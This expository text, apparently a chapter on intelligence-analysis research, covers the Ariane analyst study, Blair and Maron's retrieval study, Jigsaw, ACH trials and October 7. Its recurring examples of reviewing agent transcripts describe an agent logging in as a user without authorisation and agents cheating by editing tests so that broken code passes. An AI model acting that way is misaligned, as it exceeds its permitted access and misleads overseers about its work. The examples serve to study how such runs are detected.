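The researchers compared the four analysts who relied on at least one of the best documents with the four who relied on none. The first group spent an average of 78 minutes, read an average of 22 documents and made no inaccurate statements. The others spent an average of 32 minutes, read 7 documents and made an average of 1.5 inaccurate statements. Both groups averaged about 11 years of experience.

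Patterson and colleagues concluded that persistence explained the difference. They checked nine other explanations, such as better search tactics and prior knowledge of the accident, and found little support for any.

That conclusion rests on eight people, whom nobody had assigned to the groups at random. The difference in effort is clear enough, because even the fastest analyst in the first group took 24 minutes longer than the slowest in the second. The difference in accuracy is shakier. Only three analysts made any errors, and all three were in the second group. If errors had nothing to do with the documents, that would still happen in 5 of the 70 ways to split eight people into these two groups, or about 7 percent of the time. (The researchers' own test put the chance at 3 percent, but the 1999 report warns that its statistics are only suggestive.)

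The first group's count of zero errors is uncertain, because one table in the 1999 report lists an error by an analyst in that group, identified in the text as participant 7, while another table lists none for the group. If he did make that error, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven about 24 percent of the time.

The researchers' data are also consistent with a rival explanation, that the errors came from the choice of search terms. The three analysts who made errors had all included "1996" in their searches, which tilted the results toward early reports. Between 14 and 27 percent of the documents they retrieved dated from after 1996, compared with 33 to 44 percent for participants 2, 4, 7 and 8. Participant 8 spent only 27 minutes and read none of the best documents but made no errors, which fits this explanation better than the one about persistence.

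But participant 8 also worded the briefing cautiously, describing what "was reported", which makes it harder to say something false. Eight people are too few to tell these explanations apart.

No analyst seems to have stopped because of the deadline. The longest analysis took 96 minutes in a session of three to four hours, although questions before and after the task took up part of each session. Participant 9's search returned 29 documents. After reading an article from the day after the accident, he reread the question and said, "I've got enough information to answer this." He reported a mechanical fault because the article described a steering failure, and he never learned that the cause was software.

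He rated his confidence at three out of five and explained that he would normally look for a second independent source. Several analysts treated the exercise as a minor request, the sort that leads to a 10- or 15-minute briefing for a supervisor. They might have worked longer on a more important question. But in real work, an analyst often can't know which question is important until later.

### Three sources of error

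Some inaccurate statements came from analysts' own assumptions rather than from any document. One analyst said that insurance would cover the loss of the satellites, because satellite owners usually insure them. The Cluster satellites were a one-off scientific design on a rocket's first flight, and nobody had insured them. One headline in the file read "And it wasn't insured". Such assumptions are useful most of the time, so analysts find it hard to notice when they are relying on one.

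Other statements repeated mistakes in the documents. One report, translated from Italian, gave a convincing, technically detailed account in which the guidance system reset itself in flight and sent wrong steering data, but the system had actually shut down. Participants 6 and 7 each read this report and another that contradicted it.

Participant 7 noticed the contradiction. He chose the correct account because it was later, untranslated and from a more authoritative source. He still missed that an article he had already opened supported his choice. When Participant 6 reached the contradictory report, he was thinking about why testing had not caught the fault, and he gave no sign of seeing the conflict. Afterwards he said he was "very confident" because "everybody agrees", though he had made three inaccurate statements, more than anyone else.

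Outdated reports caused the most stubborn errors, because they had been right when they appeared. Just after the accident, the press reported that the Cluster programme would end. A month later, there was talk of rebuilding one satellite. After two months, reports said that one or four satellites would be rebuilt, and after seven months, that all four would be. Participant 6 opened seven documents, only two of which discussed the programme's future. One, from June 5, quoted a project scientist who said the programme would be discontinued. Participant 6 told the researchers that it had been cancelled.

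Checking a fact against two independent sources, the standard safeguard, would probably have prevented the other kinds of error, but it would not have helped here, because two independent newspapers from June 1996 would both have reported that the programme was over. An analyst would have had to look for a later report on the same subject, and few did. None of the eight cited finding the latest updates as a reason for confidence.

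The analysts knew how to check their sources. They described printing documents, highlighting them and marking which sources agreed, but said they tended to skip this when they were busy. The software also made checking harder, because it displayed only one document at a time.

### Judging other people's explanations

The researchers had expected the analysts to work as if making a diagnosis, by collecting observations, listing possible causes and picking the one that best explained them. They saw little of this. The documents contained journalists' and officials' explanations, with the facts already arranged to fit, rather than raw observations such as readings from the rocket. The analysts spent most of their effort deciding whose explanation to trust, and judged each one by its source, its date and whether it was a translation.

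This takes skill and works across many subjects, but an analyst can pass on an implausible explanation without asking whether it is plausible. A file like this also creates a problem for ACH, in which analysts score evidence against several hypotheses, because each item of evidence in the file comes with a hypothesis.

An agent's transcript is better in this respect. In the billing example, the commands and their outputs show directly that the agent opened Maria's file and logged in as her. The agent's final message, that the test now passes, is an interpretation of the run, and so is any summary an analysis agent writes. An investigator who reads only summaries has to judge accounts of events without seeing the events, as the Ariane analysts did.

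### The lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

The Ariane experiment couldn't show how much analysts lose when the relevant documents use words they wouldn't think of. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, had measured this with lawyers preparing the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Their file held almost 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages, and they searched it with STAIRS, an IBM product. (Two of the Ariane analysts mentioned using a database called STAIRS at work, which was presumably the same software.)

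Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many more searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents on each issue. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the file that seemed likely to contain such documents. Relevant documents usually made up less than 2 percent of the file, so random samples of the whole file would have turned up very few. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing which documents their own searches had found.

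For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, average precision was 79 percent, but average recall was only 20 percent. The best search found 79 percent of the relevant documents and the worst found under 3 percent. These recall figures are upper limits, because the parts of the file they didn't sample may have contained more relevant documents.

High precision helps explain why the lawyers were so wrong about recall. If a search returned 100 documents and 79 were relevant, it would have looked excellent to the lawyer. But at 20 percent recall, the file would have held about 395 relevant documents, including 316 the lawyer had not seen. A lawyer who believed that recall was 75 percent would have guessed that only about 26 were missing.

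The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different ways. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Critics of those involved called it an accident, but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another case, Blair and Maron found five names for a single device, including "trap correction" and "air truck". They gave up after a full week of searching, with no reason to think they had found the last one.

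Narrowing a search made things worse. Blair and Maron gave an example with invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word, and that 70 percent of the relevant documents contain it. A relevant document then has a 42 percent chance of turning up (0.6 × 0.7). For another word, the figures are 50 and 60 percent, which gives 30 percent. If the search requires both words, the chance falls to less than 13 percent:

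$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.126$$

With five required words and 50 percent for every probability, it falls to about one in a thousand.

The formula exaggerates the loss because it treats the words as independent, but a document that contains one relevant word is more likely to contain another. Searchers also try more than one query. Still, the formula describes what the Ariane analysts did when they added words until the list was short. Participant 9 required "1996", the agency's name, "satellite", "lost" and "rocket", and his 29 results included none of the nine best documents.

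Blair and Maron rejected the objection that the paralegals had chosen bad search words. If a company sells a combination lock and leaves the buyer to find the combination, they argued, the lock is at fault. They had themselves sometimes needed more than 40 hours of searching on a single request, even with decades of professional experience between them. Their reply is fair as a criticism of the product, but people who rely on the results are still missing documents, whoever is to blame.

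Better readers would not have solved this problem, because the lawyers were already good at recognising a relevant document once they saw it. When Blair and Maron secretly gave them the same documents again, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

Keyword searches of agent transcripts can fail in the same way. The billing transcript doesn't contain "unauthorised", "stolen" or "breach". The agent wrote only "this login should work" in its reasoning.

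### What Jigsaw added

Both studies led to ideas for better tools. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst* (Patterson, Woods and colleagues, 2001) sketched software that would point out weak search tactics, suggest the documents most likely to be informative, line up conflicting passages and look for later updates. These were animated mock-ups, so the designers could not measure whether they improved analysis. The report also warned that developers rushing to meet deadlines often produce expensive systems that nobody uses in real work.

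Researchers have tested one such tool, Jigsaw, against simpler methods. Jigsaw picks out the people, places and organisations named in a set of documents and displays the connections between them. An analyst can select a name, for example, and see every document that contains it. Something like this could have helped the FBI's San Diego readers in 2009, when they read Hasan's messages one at a time.

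In *How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?*, Kang, Görg and Stasko gave 16 graduate students 50 short, invented intelligence reports and 90 minutes to find a terrorist plot. Twenty-three of the reports contained clues to a planned missile attack on American airports. The other 27 described unrelated suspicious activity, such as a cocaine seizure in Florida. Four students worked in each of four conditions. Two raters scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

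| Condition | Average score out of 100 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paper copies | 50 | 23 to 87 |
| Text files with desktop search | 50 | 29 to 67 |
| Jigsaw without its visual displays, with names highlighted | 44 | 15 to 81 |
| Full Jigsaw | 80 | 58 to 95 |

The students who used the full version did much better on average. Kang and colleagues made no claim of statistical significance and doubted that so small a study could have produced it. Their scores are a little more encouraging than that. If the 16 scores had nothing to do with the tools, the four Jigsaw users would rank this high or higher only about 2 percent of the time. (This is a rough calculation from the published scores, and it lumps the other three conditions together.)

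Highlighting names did not help by itself, so the gain probably came from the displays that linked documents together. But training may account for some of it, because Jigsaw users had more time to prepare. They watched a video three days beforehand and had another 30 minutes of instruction on the day. The researchers were also testing a tool developed at their own university, Georgia Tech.

How much participants read mattered less here than it seemed to in the Ariane experiment. All eight students who worked with paper or plain text files read all 50 reports, and they averaged 50 points. One Jigsaw user opened only 23 reports and scored 90. The two experiments' results are compatible because the tasks differed. In a file of 2,000 documents, people who stop early miss the best ones. With 50 one-paragraph reports, everyone can read the whole file, and the hard part is connecting the reports.

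For the same reason, Jigsaw's result doesn't carry over easily to real overload. People can read 50 paragraphs without having to search them. With 40,000 documents, a map of every name and connection could be as hard to read as the documents themselves. The participants were also students. Kang and Stasko later acknowledged in *Examining the Use of a Visual Analytics System for Sensemaking Tasks* that case studies of analysts using such tools on their own data over long periods "are still rare".

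### Language-model assistants

A language model can avoid some of the problems the paralegals had. It can recognise that "unfortunate situation" refers to the accident and understand a misspelled word. It can also read a list of results that a person would have to cut down. Participant 5 would have needed roughly 25 hours to read all 419 of his results at the pace of the more thorough Ariane analysts, about three and a half minutes per document. A model could read them in minutes and flag a later report that all four satellites would be rebuilt.

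It is not known whether this makes intelligence analysts more accurate. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 comparing professional intelligence analysts' work with and without a language-model assistant. Trials in other professions are a weak substitute because an assistant that improves people's work on one task can make them less accurate on another.

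Without such a trial, a seller's claim that an assistant saves analysts time is little evidence that it improves their work. Participants 3, 6 and 9 finished sooner than the four analysts who relied on the best documents, but they made the six errors that appear in both of the researchers' counts. A useful trial would have to measure inaccurate statements, missed documents and the analysts' confidence in their answers. It would also need a new or invented case, because the Ariane accident is so well known that a model could probably explain its cause without opening the file.

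Mixed results seem likely. An assistant's summary adds a layer of interpretation to documents that are already other people's interpretations. If the assistant leaves out the disagreement between two reports about the guidance system, the analyst is even less likely to notice it than participant 6 was. A fluent, relevant answer may also give the same false impression of completeness as the lawyers' search results, almost four out of five of which were relevant.

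People who use analysis agents could check for this with Blair and Maron's method. They would sample the transcripts that the analysis agent did not flag and have someone read them without knowing how the agent had classified them. As with the lawsuit, sampling from everything would be inefficient when what they are looking for is rare. In the earlier example of a million agent runs, the screen missed five serious runs out of almost 990,000 that it did not flag. A reviewer who picked from these at random would have to read about 200,000 transcripts, on average, for each missed run. It would be better to sample from runs where trouble is more likely, such as those in which an agent used a password that its task did not include. The result would still be an upper limit on recall, since it could not count serious runs outside the sampled part.

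## Structured techniques put to the test: Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

An analyst who has found the right documents can still misread them. In the Ariane experiment, participant 6 opened a report that contradicted his account and later said everybody agreed. Agencies have tried to prevent such errors with structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which researchers have tested in several controlled trials.

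### Why agencies adopted it

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out ACH in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He drew on psychological research on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and discount the rest. He thought analysts often settled on an explanation early and kept it even after the evidence for it had been discredited. To counter this, he had them write down every plausible explanation and try to refute each one.

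Such techniques were largely optional until the agencies came under pressure over two failures, the September 11 attacks and the 2002 judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Nobody found such weapons after the 2003 invasion, and many people blamed confirmation bias for the error. The 2004 law that created the National Counterterrorism Center also called for "alternative analysis", as structured techniques were then known, and the techniques became a standard part of analysts' training. In 2009 the US government included ACH in its *Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for analysts. The primer called it "a highly effective technique when there is a large amount of data to absorb", but cited no evidence for this.

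ACH probably would not have prevented the Iraq error. One important source, an informant code-named Curveball, falsely claimed to have worked as an engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme. An analyst who believed him would have marked his account as strong evidence against the hypothesis that no programme existed, and the technique would then have favoured the wrong answer. ACH includes a step in which analysts check whether their conclusion rests on a few critical items. This might have drawn more attention to Curveball, but analysts would still have had to discover that he was lying.

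### The eight steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that is failing its tests, and afterwards the tests pass. A reviewer could use ACH to investigate whether the agent repaired the program as asked or cheated by changing the tests so that the broken program would pass.

1. List the possible explanations, here "followed instructions" and "cheated".
2. List the significant evidence. The tests now pass, the agent's final message reports a successful repair, and the transcript shows that the agent edited the test file.
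3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent).
4. Delete the items that do not help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.
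6. Check how much the ranking depends on a few items.
7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the other explanations are.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The edited test file is suspicious, but an honest agent sometimes has a good reason to correct an outdated test. Suppose agents edit the test file in 20 percent of honest runs and 80 percent of cheating runs. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The matrix might look like this:

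| Evidence | Followed instructions | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| The tests now pass | +1 | +1 |
| The final message reports a repair | +1 | +1 |
| The agent edited the test file | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 |

The reviewer deletes the first two rows because they fit both explanations equally well. The third counts against "followed instructions", so ACH ranks cheating first.

Now suppose that in this kind of task, agents follow their instructions in 95 percent of runs and cheat in 5 percent. Among 1,000 runs there would be 950 honest ones, 190 of them with an edited test file, and 50 in which the agent cheated, 40 of them with an edited test file. Of the 230 runs with an edited test file, the agent cheated in only 40, or about 17 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

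$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17$$

The evidence does point toward cheating, as ACH indicates, because it raises the probability from 5 to 17 percent. But the ACH matrix leaves out the starting probability, which amounts to assuming that the two explanations were equally likely at first. If they had been, Bayes' rule would have put cheating at 80 percent, and both methods would have ranked it first. The more unequal the starting probabilities, the more likely ACH is to rank the wrong explanation first. Serious misconduct by agents is presumably rare, so a reviewer of agent records would often face this problem.

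A defender of ACH could add the base rate as a fourth row and mark it −2 against cheating, which would correctly rank "followed instructions" first. But −2 is the strongest mark available, so the row would get the same mark whether agents cheat in one run in 20 or one in 1,000. If the reviewer then found two more independent items as suspicious as the edited test file, the scores would be −3 against "followed instructions" and −2 against cheating, and ACH would rank cheating first at either base rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cheating would be about 77 percent if agents cheat in one run in 20 and about 6 percent if they cheat in one in 1,000.

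The scoring rule also discards support, so an item that strongly favours one explanation and is neutral about the other does not change either score. The result also depends on where each analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and three items count somewhat more heavily against B. All of them score A at −5. The first gives each item against B a −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second gives two of them −2 and one −1, and gets a tie. The third gives all three −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

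### Fifty analysts and four tribes

ACH might still help people in practice if it prevents worse mistakes. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Most were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day ACH course and then use the technique. The other half took the course after the experiment.

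The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes, called Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact described. By Bayes' rule, the man was most likely a Conda, at 46 percent, followed by Dengo at 31, Bango at 15 and Acanda at 8. (This treats the 12 facts as independent of one another.)

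| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
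| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The control group's totals vary because some of its members didn't write down enough for the researchers to judge.

The ACH group was more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. ACH gives no guidance on base rates, and only 12 percent of the analysts who used it took the population shares into account, compared with 52 percent of the others.

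In the task, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the Conda tribe from 30 to 46 percent and that of the Acanda from 5 to 8 percent. These are about the same proportional increase, so the 12 facts fit the two tribes about equally well. An analyst who rated every fact perfectly but ignored the population shares would have struggled to choose between the most likely tribe and the least likely one.

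Most of the ACH group also didn't follow the technique. Only five of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as taught, and 19 counted evidence on both sides. The trial therefore shows more about the effect of a half-day ACH course than about ACH applied faithfully. But agencies that use ACH have to rely on analysts trained in courses like this one. Dhami and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. The British defence ministry's own handbook changes the scoring so that supporting evidence also counts. Analysts rate how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true and add up all the ratings.

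The control group had some help too, since the researchers asked its members to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most informative items and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. These instructions cover much of what ACH is meant to encourage, so the trial compared the full technique with a few sentences of advice. The control group might have done worse without this advice.

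### What improved the analysts' probabilities

The same 50 analysts then gave a probability for each tribe. Since the man belonged to exactly one, the four figures should have added up to 100 percent. The totals averaged 154 percent in the control group and 177 percent in the ACH group.

The analysts also rated how useful each fact was, and ACH clearly improved these ratings. ACH users' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of the facts' value, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But the better ratings didn't lead to better answers. Within the ACH group, the analysts who rated the facts well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly. ACH users may have learned to recognise informative evidence but not how to combine it soundly.

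Two simple corrections helped much more. The first was to adjust each analyst's four figures until they added up to 100. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent total 120, so subtracting 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. The second was to average the corrected figures across analysts. Most of the gain in accuracy came from averaging the figures of just two or three analysts.

The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the four probabilities and the correct ones. The two rows marked with an asterisk follow from the experiment's published figures but were not part of the experiment itself.

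| Answer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| ACH group | 26 |
| Control group | 21 |
| All analysts, corrected to add up to 100 | 15 |
| 25 percent for every tribe* | 13.5 |
| The tribes' shares of the population* | 9.5 |
| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 9 |

The difference between the ACH and control groups was not statistically significant, so these figures are weak evidence that ACH reduced accuracy. As the rows with asterisks show, someone who ignored all 12 facts and answered 25 percent for every tribe would have beaten the average analyst in either group. Someone who copied out the population shares would have done nearly as well as all 50 analysts combined.

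These rows also make the gain from averaging less impressive. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the average of many random answers is close to 25 percent for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer here. The analysts' ranking of the tribes is better evidence that averaging helped. The ranking steadily improved as the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, while averaging random numbers made no difference to it, so the analysts' answers contained some real information that averaging brought out.

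Evidence also comes from a classified prediction market run by US intelligence agencies, in which analysts forecast world events and could see the group's combined estimate. Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than the agencies' conventional forecasts on the same questions. But forecasting differs from working out what has already happened, and averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares.

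### When the evidence itself is uncertain

In the tribe task, every fact was certain and came with exact percentages, which real analysts almost never have. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian university graduates a more realistic problem. In each of six cases, participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They received a background check that used terms such as "likely", and statements from two informants rated for reliability on a NATO scale. One informant might be "completely reliable" while the other's reliability "cannot be judged".

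The cases had no true answer, so the researchers first asked each participant to turn the terms and ratings into probabilities, then calculated what that participant ought to conclude. Suppose the background check and the first informant point to a street artist, and the second informant points to a gang member. A participant takes "likely" to mean 75 percent, and expects the first informant to be right 55 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. A 75 percent chance gives starting odds of 3 to 1 for a street artist. The first informant raises them to about 3.7 to 1 and the second divides them by 19, so the probability that the suspect is a gang member is about 84 percent.

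The researchers randomly assigned the participants to use ACH or their own judgment. ACH users did no better on any of the measures. Both groups were much too cautious. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities averaging 33 points away from 50 percent, but their answers averaged only 13 points away after the researchers adjusted the two probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

The researchers also built the cases in mirrored pairs, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way, so a consistent participant would have given mirrored answers. On average, ACH users' answers within a pair differed by 22 points and the control group's by 18. The gap between the groups was small and just short of statistical significance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed procedure makes people more consistent.

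The matrices show one way that errors could enter. Participants' ratings leaned toward an informant's claim even when they thought the informant was no better than a coin toss, so the claim should have had no effect. The ratings leaned roughly a third as much as they did for a perfectly informative item.

These participants were members of the public with only brief instruction in ACH, so the result may not apply to trained analysts. But it agrees with other studies that Karvetski and Mandel summarise. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. In a 2020 experiment, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. An analyst could easily do this with an agent's records by giving separate rows to the agent's final message and a summary based on it.

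### How common is the bias?

ACH assumes that analysts left to themselves tend to rely on supporting evidence. In the tribe experiment, the researchers could work out how 20 members of the control group had combined the evidence. Only four had counted supporting evidence alone, while the other 16 had considered both supporting and opposing evidence.

A later experiment with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets gave a similar result. About 66 percent weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent followed ACH's recommendation to rely only on contrary evidence. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, almost everyone who had weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, but only a third of those who had relied on contrary evidence did.

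The matrix layout may even encourage the bias. In a companion experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university compared two hypotheses using evidence shown in the usual ACH layout, in the same layout with rows and columns swapped, or as text. Most people who saw the usual layout or the text chose the hypothesis that follows from counting only supporting evidence, while most who saw the swapped layout chose the other one. The researchers suggested that people take in all the evidence about a hypothesis more easily when they can read it across a row. This was a single experiment with only two hypotheses, but it suggests that nobody had checked a basic design choice before agencies began teaching it.

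These experiments probably understate confirmation bias in real work. The Dutch and British participants received evidence that the researchers had already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. An analyst with a favoured explanation may go wrong earlier, by not looking for evidence against it or not noticing that a document contradicts it. Participant 6, for example, apparently never noticed a contradiction, so he couldn't have given it a negative rating.

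### Earlier tests and conflicting reviews

Some earlier studies were more favourable to ACH. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that ACH had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). In 2004, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, gave people 60 items of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. ACH reduced participants' tendency to distort the evidence to fit the hypothesis they favoured, but only among those with little experience of analysis. The study had just 24 participants, divided among four conditions.

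The Palo Alto Research Center built software for ACH, and *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of it with 25 students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Twelve used the software and 13 drew their matrices on paper. The groups did not differ significantly in how many hypotheses or items of evidence they considered. Everyone used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether the technique itself helps. But the students liked ACH, on average scoring it at 4 or more out of 5 for improving their final reports and for thoroughness. This enthusiasm may help explain why ACH spread so widely without much evidence that it improved accuracy.

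Reviewers disagree sharply about whether ACH works. Stephen Coulthart assessed 12 structured techniques in 2017 and considered ACH effective and its evidence base highly credible. The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) examined six experiments and found little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, although parts of the technique might be useful. It advised agencies not to make ACH or training in it mandatory.

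The later review is preferable mainly because it could include the larger randomised trials, which had not appeared when Coulthart wrote. One of its two authors, David Mandel, helped run several of those trials, which limits its independence. But Whitesmith's experiment and a trial with 191 law students, both run by other researchers, also found no clear benefit from ACH. In the law students' trial, both the group that had learned ACH and the group that had not looked for evidence that might clear the suspect.

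In 2016 RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, found that the intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate structured techniques. It also ran a small pilot review of the agencies' published analysis, in which reports that used the techniques tended to consider a broader range of outcomes. This is modest evidence in the techniques' favour, but analysts may have chosen them for questions that were already more open, and a broader report is not necessarily more accurate.

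### The audit trail and the team

Defenders of ACH can reply that these trials measure the wrong thing. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommended it particularly for controversial questions, when analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. Pirolli and colleagues add that a matrix can give a group something to discuss and bring disagreements into the open. ACH could serve both purposes without making any individual more accurate.

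An audit trail would be valuable in cases like those the inquiries examined. A dated matrix would show what information an analyst had before the attack and how he or she interpreted it, which is the evidence an investigator needs to guard against hindsight bias. But the trail must accurately record the analyst's reasoning. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own final matrix, so the matrix would have misled a later reader about their reasons. In the control group, the researchers could judge the notes of 16 members, and all 16 had reached conclusions that matched their notes. A short written explanation may therefore make a better audit trail than a matrix, at least for people who have only just learned the technique. With a matrix, though, a reviewer can spot a mismatch and ask about it.

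Someone also has to check the audit trail. In the Fort Hood case, the Washington officer put his mistaken belief about Awlaki's replies in writing, but nobody in San Diego checked it against their own database.

The best evidence on team discussion comes from an experiment with a collaborative version of the software, described in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006). Teams whose members began with different opinions showed less confirmation bias than like-minded teams, but did no better than people working alone. Pirolli thought the effort of collaborating through the software had cancelled out the benefit, and that a better design might reduce that effort. The experiment was small, with nine three-person teams of students. It suggests that the mix of opinions in a team matters, but because all the teams used ACH, it can't show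 that the matrix improved anyone's discussion.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported several other methods for teamwork through a programme called CREATE. One of them, BARD, guides a group through building a Bayesian network, a diagram that links hypotheses and evidence with explicit probabilities. Unlike an ACH matrix, the network has a place for the base rate. BARD's developers reported that it improved reasoning in early experiments on suitable problems, though independent tests would be more convincing.

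### Short lists and long files

The *Tradecraft Primer* recommended ACH for large amounts of data, but participants in most of the trials had very little to read. The British analysts had 12 facts, the Canadian graduates had three items per case, and even MITRE's participants had only 60 items. In all of these experiments, the researchers had already found and extracted the evidence.

The trials therefore provide almost no evidence about data overload. ACH starts from a list of significant evidence, and compiling that list is often the hardest part of the job. Even if participant 6 had carefully filled in a matrix from the seven documents he opened, he would still have concluded that the satellite programme was over.

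The matrix also becomes a burden when the file is large. Rating a 300-step agent run against four explanations would take 1,200 ratings. A language model could fill these in within minutes, but it is still largely unknown whether it would judge a run better with a matrix than without one. The scoring rule would lead to the same errors whether a person or a model filled in the cells. A company that wants a model's opinion on whether an agent cheated would do better to ask it for a probability and tell it how often agents cheat on that kind of task.

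The eighth step of ACH is the most likely to help with overload. Analysts list what they would expect to see if each explanation were true, so they know what to search for in a large file. A reviewer who suspects that an agent cheated could look for other places where it changed a test, and for signs that it first tried to repair the program honestly. The 9/11 Commission thought that such indicators might have led the agencies to look for suspected terrorists at flight schools.

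In the tribe experiment, 18 of the 25 ACH users named at least one future observation. Of the 68 they listed, 22 might confirm their conclusion, 19 might refute it and 27 could do either. These users were therefore willing to look for evidence against their own view, but the experiment ended without giving them a file to search.

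## October 7, 2023: an attack plan that had been obtained and read

Richards Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for analysts who settle too early on the wrong explanation. Before the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023, at least one Israeli analyst put the right explanation in writing, but an officer with more authority replied that it was imaginary.

Hamas, the armed Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel at 6:29 a.m. on October 7. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, the Israeli army later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the border fence. The attackers killed some 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had known the core of the plan since 2018 and had held a detailed version since May 2022.

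### Who has investigated

The army published summaries of its investigations in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published its findings in March. A committee of experts under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. Israel National News published the army's account of the results in November 2025. The committee considered some of the investigations comprehensive and a few unsatisfactory, and found that nobody had adequately examined how the army handled the attack plan.

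Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led a separate team on that question since December 2025. In October 2026 a former army investigator complained that the team had published nothing in ten months, according to the news site Srugim.

None of these investigations covers the political leadership. In November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create an independent state commission, but the vote was preliminary and three more must follow (Karmel, *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry*). The evidence is therefore weaker than for September 11. Much of it is the army's account of itself, or press reports of documents and testimony that outsiders can't read.

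### The plan

Israeli officers called the plan "Jericho Wall". Raad Saad, then head of operations in Hamas's military wing, had drawn it up, and it centered on overrunning the Gaza Division, the Israeli army unit that guards the border.

Israel learned of the plan in stages. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's summary of a report by the broadcaster Kan, the first intelligence about a plan to break through the division's defences dates to 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the army drew up guidelines for studying the threat, but no serious preparations followed. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, uncovered the 2022 version, which was much more specific and ran to about 40 pages.

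In its first assessment, in 2022, the Gaza Division wrote that it couldn't yet tell whether Hamas had fully adopted the plan, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Nightly's *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but it needed a follow-up. On July 27, 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out, Ynetnews reported.

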